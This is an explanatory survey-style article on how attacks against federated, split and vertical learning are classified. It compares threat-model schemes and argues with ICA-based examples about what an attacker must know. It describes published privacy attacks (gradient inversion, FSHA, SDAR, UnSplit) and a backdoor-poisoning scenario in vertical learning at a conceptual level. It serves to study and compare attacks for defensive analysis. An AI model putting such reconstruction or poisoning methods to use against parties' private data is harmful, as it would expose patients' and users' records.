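# How Attacks on Collaborative Learning Are Classified: Auxiliary Data, Knowledge of the Model, and the Attacker's Role

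## How collaborative training works and what each party sees

Collaborative learning methods let several parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own raw data. The parties may be millions of phones, a handful of hospitals, or a bank and a retailer with the same customers. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) write in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* that parties use these methods because each usually has too little data to train a good model alone, and privacy law or worries about ownership keep them from pooling their data. Google trains models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, this way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, also mention Apple's speech recognition for Siri and systems that hospitals and banks have built for medical records and fraud detection.

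The raw data stay where they are, but the parties must exchange messages computed from those private data. The messages differ by protocol, and an attacker's chances of success depend on which ones it receives and what else it knows.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the layers, measures the error of the output with a function called the loss, and computes the gradient, which has one entry per weight giving the direction in which a small change to that weight would raise the loss. Each weight then moves a small step in the opposite direction, and the process repeats many thousands of times. Below, "server" and "client" mean whoever controls the machine. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker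 at either point as someone with root access, whether by design or through a break-in.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, every client trains a full copy of the model and a central server coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and described two algorithms for it. In both, the server starts each round by picking some of the clients at random and sending them the current weights, $w_t$.

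In the simpler algorithm, FedSGD, client $k$ runs all its local examples through the model once, computes the average gradient $g_k$ and sends it back. The server then takes a single step with the weighted average of what it received:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total number of examples, so a client with more data gets more weight.

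In FedAvg, the second algorithm, the client takes many steps before it reports to the server. It splits its $n_k$ examples into batches of size $B$ and goes through them $E$ times, which takes $E n_k / B$ steps. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps. It then returns its new weights, and the server averages the weights of all the clients. This reduces communication, which helps because phones have slow uploads and plenty of idle computing power. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication with FedAvg than with FedSGD.

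FedAvg also gives the server a blurrier message. Take a client that makes just two steps, on batches $b_1$ and $b_2$. The server knows the starting weights $w_0$ and receives the final ones, $w_2$, so it can compute the difference:

$$w_2 - w_0 = -\eta\,\big[\nabla \ell(w_0; b_1) + \nabla \ell(w_1; b_2)\big]$$

The client never sends the intermediate weights $w_1$. After two local steps, the server therefore has only the sum of two gradients, and it does not know the weights at which the second was computed. After 240 steps, it has a sum of 240 gradients. In FedSGD, it has one exact gradient, computed at weights it chose. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) treat this as the main difference between the two protocols from the server's side in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on shared gradients.

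Apart from the updates, the server holds the whole model, because it hands the model out. Du and colleagues add that it normally knows the dimensions of the data and how many examples each client has. A client also gets the whole model, in every round it joins, but the weights it receives already blend everybody's contributions, and no other client's individual update reaches it. (With only two clients this protection is worth nothing. Either can subtract its own share from the average, if it knows the weighting, and is left with the other's.)

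How often a client sees the model depends on the setting. Avent and colleagues distinguish systems of phones, where a device probably takes part once in training a given model, from consortia of 2 to 100 organisations, where each member can join every round and watch the model change. The figure for phones is a rule of thumb. In one Gboard training run, Daly and colleagues put the maximum for a single device at eight of the 5,000 rounds.

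A gradient can reveal private data without a sophisticated attack. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word. Such a model commonly has some weights that belong to a single vocabulary word and are used only when that word occurs in the input. The gradient entries for these weights are zero for every word the user has not typed, so anyone who holds the update can use the nonzero entries to tell which words the user recently typed.

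### Split learning

Federated learning asks a lot of the client, which must store and train the entire network. Split learning cuts the network in two. The client keeps the first layers, $f$, the server keeps the rest, $g$, and neither party has the other's part. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, worked out the main configurations with hospitals in mind. One training step of the basic version, known as vanilla split learning, runs like this:

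1. The client feeds a batch of private inputs $X$ through its layers and sends the server the activations $Z = f(X)$, along with the labels $Y$.
2. The server computes the prediction $g(Z)$, compares it with $Y$ to get the loss $L$, and updates $g$.
3. The server sends back $\partial L / \partial Z$, the gradient at the cut, and nothing else.
4. The client carries the chain rule on through its own layers and updates $f$.

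Split learning requires much less computation from each client than federated learning. Vepakomma and colleagues report that, with 100 clients and a standard image-recognition task, each client performed about 0.15 trillion operations under split learning and 29.4 trillion under federated learning. In a second comparison, with 100 clients, split learning used twice as much bandwidth per client as federated learning, but with 500 clients it used half as much.

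In split learning, the server receives a separate set of activations for each example but does not know the function $f$ that produced them. A federated server receives a single update that merges all of a client's examples, and it knows which model produced that update. The split-learning client sees its own data, $f$ and the gradient at the cut, but not $g$ or the activations of other clients.

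When there are many clients, the server's operator may have access to $f$, depending on how the clients share it. In the oldest arrangement, the clients take turns training and each passes its copy of $f$ to the next, so clients know each other's layers. In split federated learning, a hybrid, the clients train in parallel and periodically send their copies of $f$ to a second server for averaging. If one company runs both servers, it has $f$.

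*Love or Hate?* (2023), a paper on encrypting the exchanged activations, points out that vanilla split learning also reveals the labels, which for a hospital may be diagnoses. The U-shaped variant fixes this by returning the last layers to the client. The client sends activations to the server, which runs the middle layers and sends its own activations back. The client then runs the last layers, computes the loss against labels it has kept, and sends a gradient to the server. The server completes the backward pass through its layers and returns the gradient at the first cut. Activations and gradients now each cross the network twice, which doubles the traffic.

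The choice between the two matters much more for language models than for images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that when a model learns to predict the next word, the label for each position is the word that follows. The labels are therefore the input text shifted by one place, so a client that sends them to the server reveals its documents.

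### Vertical learning

In vertical learning, clients hold different information about the same people, whereas in the protocols so far they hold the same kind of information about different people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict an applicant's risk and enlists a maker of wearable devices and a health centre. The insurer, which has the labels, is the "active" party. The other two are "passive" parties, in a different sense from the passive attacker described below.

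Before training, the parties find the people they have in common using private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the shared identifiers and hides the rest. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes the general training loop. Party $k$ runs its features through its local model and sends the output $H_k$ to the active party. The active party feeds all the outputs into a top model, computes the loss, and updates the top model. It also sends each party only the gradient for its own output, $\partial L / \partial H_k$, which the party uses to update its local model.

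This is split learning with several clients, each holding different columns of one table. Vepakomma and colleagues had already proposed it for a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory with the same patients. In a simpler variant, the active party has no upper layers to train and combines the outputs with a fixed function.

The active party sees the labels, the top model, any features of its own, and every passive party's output for every person. A passive party sees its own features, its own local model and the gradients it receives. It does not get the labels, and Zhao and colleagues stress that it may not know the task or even how many categories the model distinguishes, since the insurer has no obligation to say. After training, a federated client can use the finished model alone, but in vertical learning the insurer needs fresh outputs from its partners for each new applicant, so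 a dishonest partner keeps its influence.

### What attackers want, and how far they go

Most attacks on collaborative learning aim to uncover information about the training data. A reconstruction attack tries to recover training inputs, such as photographs, sentences, or rows of a medical record. Researchers call it gradient inversion when the attacker works from the gradients or updates of federated learning. Label inference seeks only the labels. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the training set contained it. If the training set consists of a clinic's patients, the answer alone can reveal that someone was a patient there. Property inference targets a general trait of the dataset that the owner never meant to reveal.

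Poisoning is different because the attacker wants to change the model, by manipulating either data or updates. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. In the insurance example, the wearable firm could train the joint model to associate a particular pattern in the firm's outputs with approval, then insert that pattern for an ineligible applicant. The model would behave normally for all other applicants.

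A party's role limits which of these attacks it can attempt. A table in *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), a survey of the attacks known at the time, lists poisoning as an attack by clients, recovery of exact inputs and labels as an attack by the server, and membership and property inference as open to both.

The same survey distinguishes passive attackers from active ones. A passive attacker, also called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the protocol and analyses what it receives. An active, or malicious, attacker departs from the protocol by modifying, replaying or dropping messages. Both the server and the clients can be passive or active attackers. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a malicious server can alter the clients' model parameters, change the architecture or distort the training process. With malicious clients, it also matters how many there are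 and whether they work together.

Black-box access to a model means being able to feed it chosen inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the architecture and the weights. Federated learning gives every participant white-box access to the shared model by design. A split-learning server that only follows the protocol has less than black-box access to $f$, because it sees the outputs but the client chooses the inputs and does not share them.

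### Two protections, and a change of design

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. In the version by Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total. In the typing example, the server would learn that somebody in the group had typed a word, but not who. A server colluding with all the clients but one can still subtract their updates from the sum to recover the last client's update. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes that this limit applies to any scheme that computes a sum.

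Differential privacy limits what the result of training reveals by adding random noise during training. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's records and any set $S$ of outcomes, $P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, any given outcome of training is about as likely with that person's records as without them, whatever else the attacker knows.

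Google has recently moved away from exchanging gradients. In the system Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them. Training runs on Google's side inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor designed to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. The phones release their data only to programs that appear in a public log. The operator gets differentially private results and can see which encrypted uploads went into each round, but not their contents. The new system trained a Japanese keyboard model on data from 17.8 million devices, compared with 8.5 million under the old system, in which phones computed gradients and secure aggregation hid them.

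An operator who never sees an individual gradient cannot invert one, but this protection depends heavily on the hardware. Avent and colleagues had advised strongly against sending raw examples to such environments, because gradients would expose less than the data if the hardware's protection failed. Daniel Ramage and Zachary Garrett co-authored both papers. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this type has known weaknesses, and they have so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters.

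### The views side by side

| Protocol | Role | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, FedSGD | Server | Full model; each client's exact gradient | Raw data |
| Federated, FedAvg | Server | Full model; each client's total change after many steps | Raw data; intermediate weights |
| Federated with secure aggregation | Server | Full model; sum of the updates | Any single client's update |
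| Federated, all versions | Client | Full model in the rounds it joins; its own data | Other clients' individual updates |
| Vanilla split | Server | $g$; activations for each example; labels | Inputs; $f$ |
| Vanilla split | Client | $f$; its own data and labels; gradient at the cut | $g$ |
| U-shaped split | Server | Middle layers; activations; gradients | Inputs; labels; first and last layers |
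| U-shaped split | Client | First and last layers; its own data and labels; the server's activations; gradient at the first cut | Middle layers |
| Vertical | Active party | Labels; top model; every party's outputs | Other parties' features and local models |
| Vertical | Passive party | Its own features and local model; gradients for its own outputs | Labels; top model; often the task itself |

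## How researchers describe the attacker

The reported success of an attack on collaborative learning depends on what the attacker knows and how willing it is to break the rules. Researchers call this description of the attacker the threat model, and an attack's success rate means little without it. Suppose one team gives its attacker thousands of images resembling the victim's, while another gives its attacker the structure of the victim's model and no images. If the first attacker produces sharper reconstructions, the reason may be a better method or just the images it was given.

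Several groups have proposed standard ways to describe threat models. Their schemes overlap but differ on which assumptions are strong, and some use a single scale for properties that need several.

### Split learning: behaviour, data and model

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, use three properties to describe a split-learning server that attacks its clients.

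In the paper that introduces the SDAR attack, a server is passive if the messages it sends follow the protocol, whatever it computes in private. In SDAR, the server trains several extra networks, including an imitation of the client model. It keeps its own layers, $g$, fixed while training the imitation, because the protocol allows it to update $g$ only on the client's batches. The client therefore receives exactly the gradients that an honest server would have sent.

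The data assumption concerns whether the server has an auxiliary dataset distributed much like the private data. The model assumption concerns whether the server knows the architecture or weights of the client model, $f$.

Zhu and colleagues use these properties to compare five attacks. In FSHA, the feature-space hijacking attack, the server sends false gradients that steer the client model. UnSplit searches for inputs and weights that would produce the activations, and EXACT uses the client's real weights. PCAT and SDAR train an imitation of the client model on auxiliary data.

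| Attack | Recovers | Server's behaviour | Auxiliary inputs | Auxiliary labels | Client architecture | Client weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSHA | Inputs | Active | Required | Not used | Helps | Not used |
| UnSplit | Inputs and labels | Passive | Not used | Not used | Required | Not used |
| EXACT | Inputs and labels | Passive | Not used | Not used | Required | Required |
| PCAT | Inputs and labels | Passive | Required | Required | Helps | Not used |
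| SDAR | Inputs and labels | Passive | Required | Required | Helps | Not used |

"Helps" means that the attack runs without the item but can do better with it. UnSplit requires the server to know the client's architecture. SDAR does not, but Zhu and colleagues first assume that the server knows the architecture, and only later assume that it knows just the input and output dimensions of $f$. The "Required" entries therefore list the least an attacker needs, and a paper's best results may come from an attacker that has more than that.

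In their 2026 survey of split learning for language models, Liu and colleagues list twelve attacks with three columns for the attacker's knowledge: client architecture, client weights and auxiliary dataset. A tick means "required/known" and a cross means "not required/unknown", so the table doesn't separate what an attacker knows from what the attack needs. An attacker that knows the architecture but could manage without it fits both marks.

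Liu and colleagues' table has a column that Zhu and colleagues' lacks, which records whether the attack takes place during training, after training has converged, or at inference, when the finished model is in use. Timing matters because $f$ changes at every training step and is fixed afterwards, and Zhu and colleagues consider a fixed $f$ easier to invert. Zhu and colleagues classify UnSplit as a training-time attack, while Liu and colleagues list it under inference. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, also sort split-learning attacks by when the leak occurs, as well as by the attacker's role, the kind of privacy risk and the location of the weakness.

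Descriptions of PCAT are similarly inconsistent. Its row in the table is identical to SDAR's, and Zhu and colleagues write that the two attacks share a threat model. But earlier in the same paper they call their own assumption stricter, because PCAT's auxiliary dataset is allowed to contain some of the client's private examples and SDAR's is not. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, treat this as a basic flaw, objecting that PCAT "unduly depends on the availability of partial private data". Liu and colleagues describe PCAT only as using a small auxiliary dataset. A hospital confident that none of its records have leaked would draw different conclusions from these three descriptions.

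Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, break the attacker's knowledge down further. They group what they call constraints under four headings:

- **Dataset:** access to data from a similar domain. An exact match with the private data is unnecessary.
- **Knowledge:** what the server knows about the learning task, and sometimes whether it uses the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the client.
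- **Architecture exposure:** what the server knows about the client's layers.
- **Labels and classification:** the number of classes, or a few labelled examples. Some attacks need a single labelled example per class.

The items under "knowledge" and "labels" are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary parts of the set-up. In vanilla split learning, a server that computes the loss must know the task. The server in the U-shaped variant, or a passive party in vertical learning, may not know it, and an attack designed around the task then needs an extra assumption.

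### Federated learning: a ranking by accessibility

In federated learning the server hands out the model, so it knows the architecture and weights in every attack. To study what else the server might have, Du and colleagues sort the assumptions behind gradient inversion into six levels, according to how easily an attacker could meet each one in practice.

| Level | What the attacker has | Du and colleagues' reason for the placing |
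|---|---|---|
| 0, basic information | Gradient, model, dimensions of the data, number of examples | The server gets these in the normal course of training |
| 1, priors | General regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values | Anyone can look these up or observe them |
| 2, data distribution | Statistical character of the client's data, enough to train an image generator beforehand | Clients need not disclose it, but the server can sometimes approximate it with public data |
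| 3, training details | Client's learning rate, batch size, number of passes, optimizer | The server typically lacks them |
| 4, batch-normalization statistics | Mean and variance of each batch at certain layers | Clients need not upload them and can replace the layers |
| 5, malicious behaviour | Freedom to alter the model or the protocol | Clients can easily detect it |

Level 4 involves batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs using the average and spread of the current batch. An attacker wants these two figures because they summarise the private examples.

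Du and colleagues regard Levels 0 and 1 as easy to satisfy and Levels 2 to 4 as strong assumptions. They consider Level 5 "over-assumed" because such attacks lack stealth. They also argue that some of the impressive results in gradient inversion depend heavily on extra assumptions. A new attack that reconstructs larger images or batches may therefore do so by relying on a higher level of assumptions.

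The numbered placings are less certain than they look, because accessibility depends on the deployment. For example, Zhu and colleagues, who need much the same thing as Level 2 for SDAR, call it a "common and reasonable assumption". They argue that client and server must agree on the task and the type of data before they can choose a network and decide where to cut it, so the server knows what kind of public data to collect. Du and colleagues accept part of this, and mention that a server whose clients hold photographs of faces could use a public collection of faces. The disagreement is probably about how closely the public data must resemble the clients' data. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judge that these attacks may have limited practical use if they need strong similarity, and add that nobody has analysed the matter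 systematically.

How easily an attacker reaches Level 3 depends on who writes the client's software. A company that writes the training code in its own phone app chooses the batch size and the number of passes, so it reaches Level 3 automatically. Where hospitals each run their own training code, Du and colleagues' placement of Level 3 looks right.

Researchers already disagree about Level 5. Carletti and colleagues report that researchers long dismissed attacks by a malicious server because clients could notice them, but that newer attacks alter the model in ways hard to detect. They conclude that the practical threat may be growing. Both surveys appeared at the same security conference in August 2025.

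### Role and behaviour

Du and colleagues rank servers only. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, classify gradient inversion attacks by whether the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server or a malicious client. They chose this scheme because earlier surveys had concentrated on the honest-but-curious server and neglected the other two.

Their three types combine two separate properties. Role is the attacker's place in the protocol, which determines the messages it receives. Behaviour is whether the attacker departs from the protocol. Two roles and two behaviours make four combinations, but their three types leave out the honest-but-curious client. Shabbir and colleagues list all four for split learning.

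In a federation of two, a client that obeys every rule can still work out the other's update, so the fourth combination is a real one. Its omission is understandable, because a federated client sees only the blended weights, which seem to offer it little to invert. Most of the 107 publications from 2016 to 2025 that Carletti and colleagues reviewed also treat the central server as the attacker, which makes it easy to read "malicious" as "malicious server".

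Describing an attacker's role and behaviour separately makes comparisons easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues report that honest-but-curious servers can usually recover single images but struggle with large batches, whereas malicious participants can bypass secure aggregation and isolate one person's example. If both attackers are servers, they differ only in behaviour, so the malicious server's gain must come from breaking the protocol. An honest-but-curious server and a malicious client also differ in role, and the client might do worse because it receives less information, however aggressive it is.

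Malicious servers deviate from the protocol to different degrees. A split-learning server may falsify only the gradients it returns. In federated learning, the server may change the values of existing weights or insert a new layer at the front of the model, and Du and colleagues treat these as different kinds of attack. Shi and colleagues also include servers that send different models to different clients and servers that enlist fake clients, known as sybils. In many of these attacks, every message has the expected format and clients train and upload as they should, but the weights the server chose cause the damage.

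Attackers in the same role can also have different levels of access. Secure aggregation limits what a federated server can see, and a client in a small consortium sees the model far more often than a phone does. A server that also controls fake clients has two roles at once, so a single label doesn't describe it.

Some researchers treat detectability as a further degree of behaviour, as Du and colleagues do at Level 5, but it depends on the victim as much as on the attacker. Shabbir and colleagues count FSHA among the attacks that evade detection, while Zhu and colleagues write that clients can easily detect it and cite two defences built to do so. A client that runs one of those defences may catch the server, while one that runs neither will not, even though the server has the same powers in both cases.

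### Why the assumptions do not form a single scale

Behaviour, data and model can all vary while the role stays fixed. To compare two attackers in the same role, write each as a triple $a = (b, d, m)$ for its behaviour, its data and its knowledge of the model. Attacker $a'$ is at least as strong as attacker $a$, written $a \preceq a'$, if it has at least as much on every coordinate:

$$a \preceq a' \iff b \le b',\quad d \le d',\quad m \le m'$$

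The definition is useful because an attacker can always ignore an advantage. A malicious server can choose to follow the protocol, and a server with auxiliary data can leave it on the disk. So if $a \preceq a'$, anything $a$ can do, $a'$ can do too. An attack that works for the weaker attacker is therefore the more worrying result. In the other direction, a defence that stopped every possible attack by $a'$ would also stop $a$. (Stopping one particular attack by $a'$ guarantees much less.)

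The definition doesn't rank two attackers if each has something the other lacks, so it gives only a partial order. For example, one passive server may have a dataset resembling the client's but not know the client's architecture, while another knows the architecture but has no data. Neither is stronger under this definition. Experiments are needed to find out which recovers more, and the answer may change with the dataset, the network and the depth of the cut.

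This situation is the rule among the five attacks in Zhu and colleagues' table. Five attacks make ten pairs. Going by what each attack requires, only two pairs can be ordered:

- UnSplit needs strictly less than EXACT, since a server that knows the weights also knows the architecture.
- PCAT and SDAR need the same things according to the table, and SDAR needs slightly less if one counts the ban on private examples in its auxiliary dataset.

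In the other eight pairs, each attack needs something that its counterpart does not. For example, FSHA requires a server that breaks the protocol but needs only unlabelled data, while SDAR works for an honest-but-curious server but needs labels. Zhu and colleagues report that SDAR comes close to the performance of an active attack. This is notable for a passive attack, although SDAR relies on labels that FSHA does not need. They acknowledge this drawback and leave open whether a passive attack could succeed with unlabelled data alone.

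Attackers cannot always be ranked, even by their knowledge of the model alone. An attacker that knows only the dimensions of $f$ is weaker than one that knows its architecture, which is weaker than one that knows the exact weights. But an attacker with black-box access, which can query $f$ without knowing its layers, cannot be ranked against one that knows the layers but cannot query $f$. An attacker's knowledge can also fall between the architecture and the exact weights. Companies often fine-tune a public language model, meaning they train it a little further on their own data, and the client's layers then usually stay close to weights that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues call an attacker in this position "semi-white-box", a category that does not fit their yes-or-no column for client weights.

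A few labelled examples per class and a large unlabelled collection also cannot be ranked against each other as auxiliary data. Examples from the private dataset are more useful to an attacker than the same number of similar examples from elsewhere, but a handful of them may be less useful than 50,000 public images.

Du and colleagues' six levels reasonably rank individual assumptions by how hard each is to satisfy. Using an attack's level to measure its attacker is a problem, however, because an attacker can satisfy any combination of assumptions. If every server satisfies Level 0 and may or may not satisfy each of the other five, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible attackers, but labelling each by its highest level gives only six labels.

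Some attacks that Du and colleagues review combine levels. In one, a malicious server tunes the model's first layer with an auxiliary dataset distributed like the client's data. That server has both Level 5 and Level 2, and Level 5 alone would not be enough for the attack as described. Du and colleagues also cite one attack on FedAvg under both Level 3 and Level 4. They place another attack at Level 5. According to Shi and colleagues, the server in that attack separates individual updates from their sum using device statistics that show how often each client took part, which is a kind of knowledge no level covers.

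The levels are also not in order of strength, although the numbering can give that impression. A server that knows the distribution of the client's data (Level 2) and one that knows the client's batch size and learning rate (Level 3) cannot be ranked against each other by strength. The Level 3 server may be rarer in practice, but its higher number does not imply that it recovers more. A client that defends against Level 3 attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to Level 2 attacks.

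The ranking also does not carry over to split learning, because Level 0 includes the model, which a split-learning server lacks. SDAR's server has a form of Level 2 without all of Level 0. UnSplit's server has the client's architecture, which is part of Level 0, but not the weights. Carletti and colleagues avoid some of these problems for federated learning by describing eight threat models. They separate passive from active servers, then divide each group by whether the server has auxiliary knowledge or substitute data. They criticise earlier work for discussing threat levels only broadly.

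The levels are still a quick way to judge how much an attack assumes, provided the reader lists all the assumptions and not just the highest. The ordering by triples does have a lowest point, because one attacker can have the minimum on all three coordinates. In split learning, this is a passive server with no auxiliary data and no knowledge of the client's architecture or weights. None of the five attacks in Zhu and colleagues' table assumes an attacker this weak.

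## Why the attacker must know something about the data or the model

A passive server in split learning receives the client's activations for every private example, often thousands of numbers each. Without auxiliary data or knowledge of the client's layers, these activations are not enough for the server to determine the input. A client small enough to work through by hand shows why, and what the server gains from having the data or knowing the layers.

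### A client with four weights

Suppose each private record is a pair of numbers and the client model is a single linear layer, $z = Wx$. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The server sees only $z$. If it knows the weights, it can recover the record exactly, without auxiliary data, by solving two equations. The second gives $x_2 = 1$, and the first, $x_1 + x_2 = 3$, then gives $x_1 = 2$.

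Now suppose the server knows only the architecture, which here means that $W$ is some 2-by-2 matrix. It can guess any invertible matrix $M$ and compute $\hat{x} = M^{-1}z$, and $M\hat{x}$ will equal $z$. Guessing the identity matrix gives $(3, 1)$, and guessing the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 gives $(1, 1)$. Every pair except $(0, 0)$ is the answer for some $M$. Collecting more activations doesn't help, because the records computed with any one $M$ will fit all of them.

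Some knowledge of the data narrows this down. Say the server knows that the two components of $x$ have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix is the identity. The covariance matrix of the activations is then $WW^T$, which the server can estimate from many records. It can "whiten" the activations, that is, multiply them by a matrix that turns their covariance into the identity. The symmetric choice is

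$$(WW^T)^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (WW^T)^{-1/2} z = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{5} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.24 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The server's estimate has the same length as the true record, $\sqrt{5}$, but its direction is off by about 27 degrees. $W$ has four unknown entries, and a symmetric 2-by-2 covariance matrix supplies only three numbers, which leaves one angle undetermined. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, make the same count for $n$ inputs, with roughly $n^2/2$ covariances for $n^2$ weights. For a linear layer that turns a 32-by-32 colour image (3,072 numbers) into equally many outputs, about 4.7 million degrees of freedom remain.

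Independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent signals from mixtures of them, can remove the rotation if the components of $x$ are independent and not Gaussian. Suppose each component is usually near zero and occasionally large. A plot of many whitened activations then shows a cross with tilted arms, and the server rotates the plot until the arms line up with the axes. A cross looks the same after a quarter turn or a flip, so the order and signs of the components stay unknown. The server is left with eight candidates, $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$ and $(\pm 1, \pm 2)$.

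If both components are Gaussian, the plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no method can find the rotation. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, note that linear ICA tolerates at most one Gaussian component. Adding Gaussian noise to the activations would blur each record but wouldn't hide $W$ if the hidden components contain no Gaussian part of their own. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the mixing matrix remains recoverable in that case, up to the usual ambiguities.

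The server could work out $W$ from pairs of inputs and activations. If it could feed $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to the client, the resulting activations would be the two columns of $W$. Real networks need more pairs, though not a huge number. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes an attacker with query access to a finished model who trains an inversion network on fewer than 4,096 pairs, under 0.32% of the standard ImageNet-1K photo collection.

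An auxiliary dataset does not contain such pairs. The server lacks the client's activations for its own inputs $x'$, and it lacks the inputs that produced the client's activations it does have. Simulators, the subject of the next section, are meant to generate the missing half of each pair.

### The same argument for any client

Nothing in this depends on the client being linear. Let $p$ be any invertible map on the inputs, for example one that swaps red and blue in every photograph. Then

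$$f(X) = (f \circ p^{-1})(p(X)).$$

A client with model $f$ and data $X$ sends exactly the same activations as a client with model $f \circ p^{-1}$ and data $p(X)$.

Even a server that observes all of training and has unlimited computing power could not tell the two clients apart. The other client can apply $p^{-1}$ as a fixed preprocessing step and then train the same layers as the real one. Those layers receive $X$ and the labels are the same, so the activations, gradients and updates are also the same.

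To choose between them, the server has to reject either $p(X)$ or $f \circ p^{-1}$. If $p$ scrambles the pixels, $p(X)$ looks like static, and a server that knows the client holds photographs can discard it. A server that knows the architecture can discard $f \circ p^{-1}$ if it does not have the right form. Most image networks begin with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the picture and cannot undo an arbitrary scrambling of pixels. Its filters can undo a swap of red and blue, though, so the server cannot tell from the architecture alone which colour is which.

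Zhu and colleagues saw this in practice when they ran UnSplit, an attack that relies on knowing the architecture, against standard networks. The reconstructed images were unrecognisable wherever they tried splitting the network. Their explanation is that different inputs can produce matching activations.

Under this argument, the server still gets some information, because $p$ cannot hide relations between records. Two identical records produce identical activations if the client processes them with the same weights. *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on a defence for split learning, also cites work that infers labels by clustering the data sent across the cut. A server in the U-shaped variant might therefore work out which patients share a diagnosis without being able to reconstruct any scan.

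### Knowing the exact distribution

A server could learn at most the exact distribution of $X$ from auxiliary data alone, without pairs or labels. It could then rule out every map $p$ except the measure-preserving automorphisms, for which $p(X)$ has the same distribution as $X$. For a linear client with Gaussian data, these include all the rotations. If $f$ can be any smooth invertible function, infinitely many such maps exist, whatever the data look like.

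This result comes from nonlinear ICA, where researchers try to recover hidden sources from nonlinear mixtures. Here, the private inputs are the sources and the activations are the mixtures. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Gresele and colleagues describe a simple way to build some of them. For example, a customer might be at the 90th percentile for income and the 50th for distance from the nearest shop, with the two treated as independent.

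1. Replace each value by the point at the same percentile of a standard bell curve, which gives $(1.28, 0)$.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives $(0.91, 0.91)$.
3. Convert back to percentiles. The customer is now at the 82nd percentile for both.

Doing this to every customer produces an invented population with exactly the same distribution as the real one, but nearly every record in it is wrong. Some client model would turn these invented records into the activations the server saw.

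Real features are rarely independent, but their dependence doesn't solve the attacker's problem. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) includes a proof that a suitable transformation turns any random vector into independent Gaussian components. The server could apply such a transformation to photographs, rotate the result and transform back.

Attacks with auxiliary data work in practice, so something must exclude most of these alternatives. One likely reason is that a real client model is not an arbitrary function. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions on the mixing function alone that make the sources recoverable, up to their order and a separate distortion of each one. Labels probably help too, because a server that holds them can require $p$ to preserve the distribution within every class, and far fewer maps do so.

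A single known pair can also help a great deal. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) study a problem of the same form, in which an unknown map produced one of two unpaired collections from the other. Methods that only match the distributions turned a handwritten 7 into a different digit. Shrestha and colleagues prove that one known pair determines the map exactly if the map is invertible and sparse enough, subject to a technical condition. The map is sparse enough if, for each input coordinate, there is a group of outputs for which it is the only coordinate they all depend on. With images of 128 by 128 pixels, they find that ten pairs or fewer usually give sensible results.

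For split learning, this suggests that one leaked private record could matter far more than its share of the dataset would imply, if the server can tell which activations belong to it. But the theorem does not cover an ordinary convolutional client working on colour photographs. Every output that depends on a pixel's red value also depends on its green and blue values, so no group of outputs isolates one colour.

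### Attacks with neither assumption

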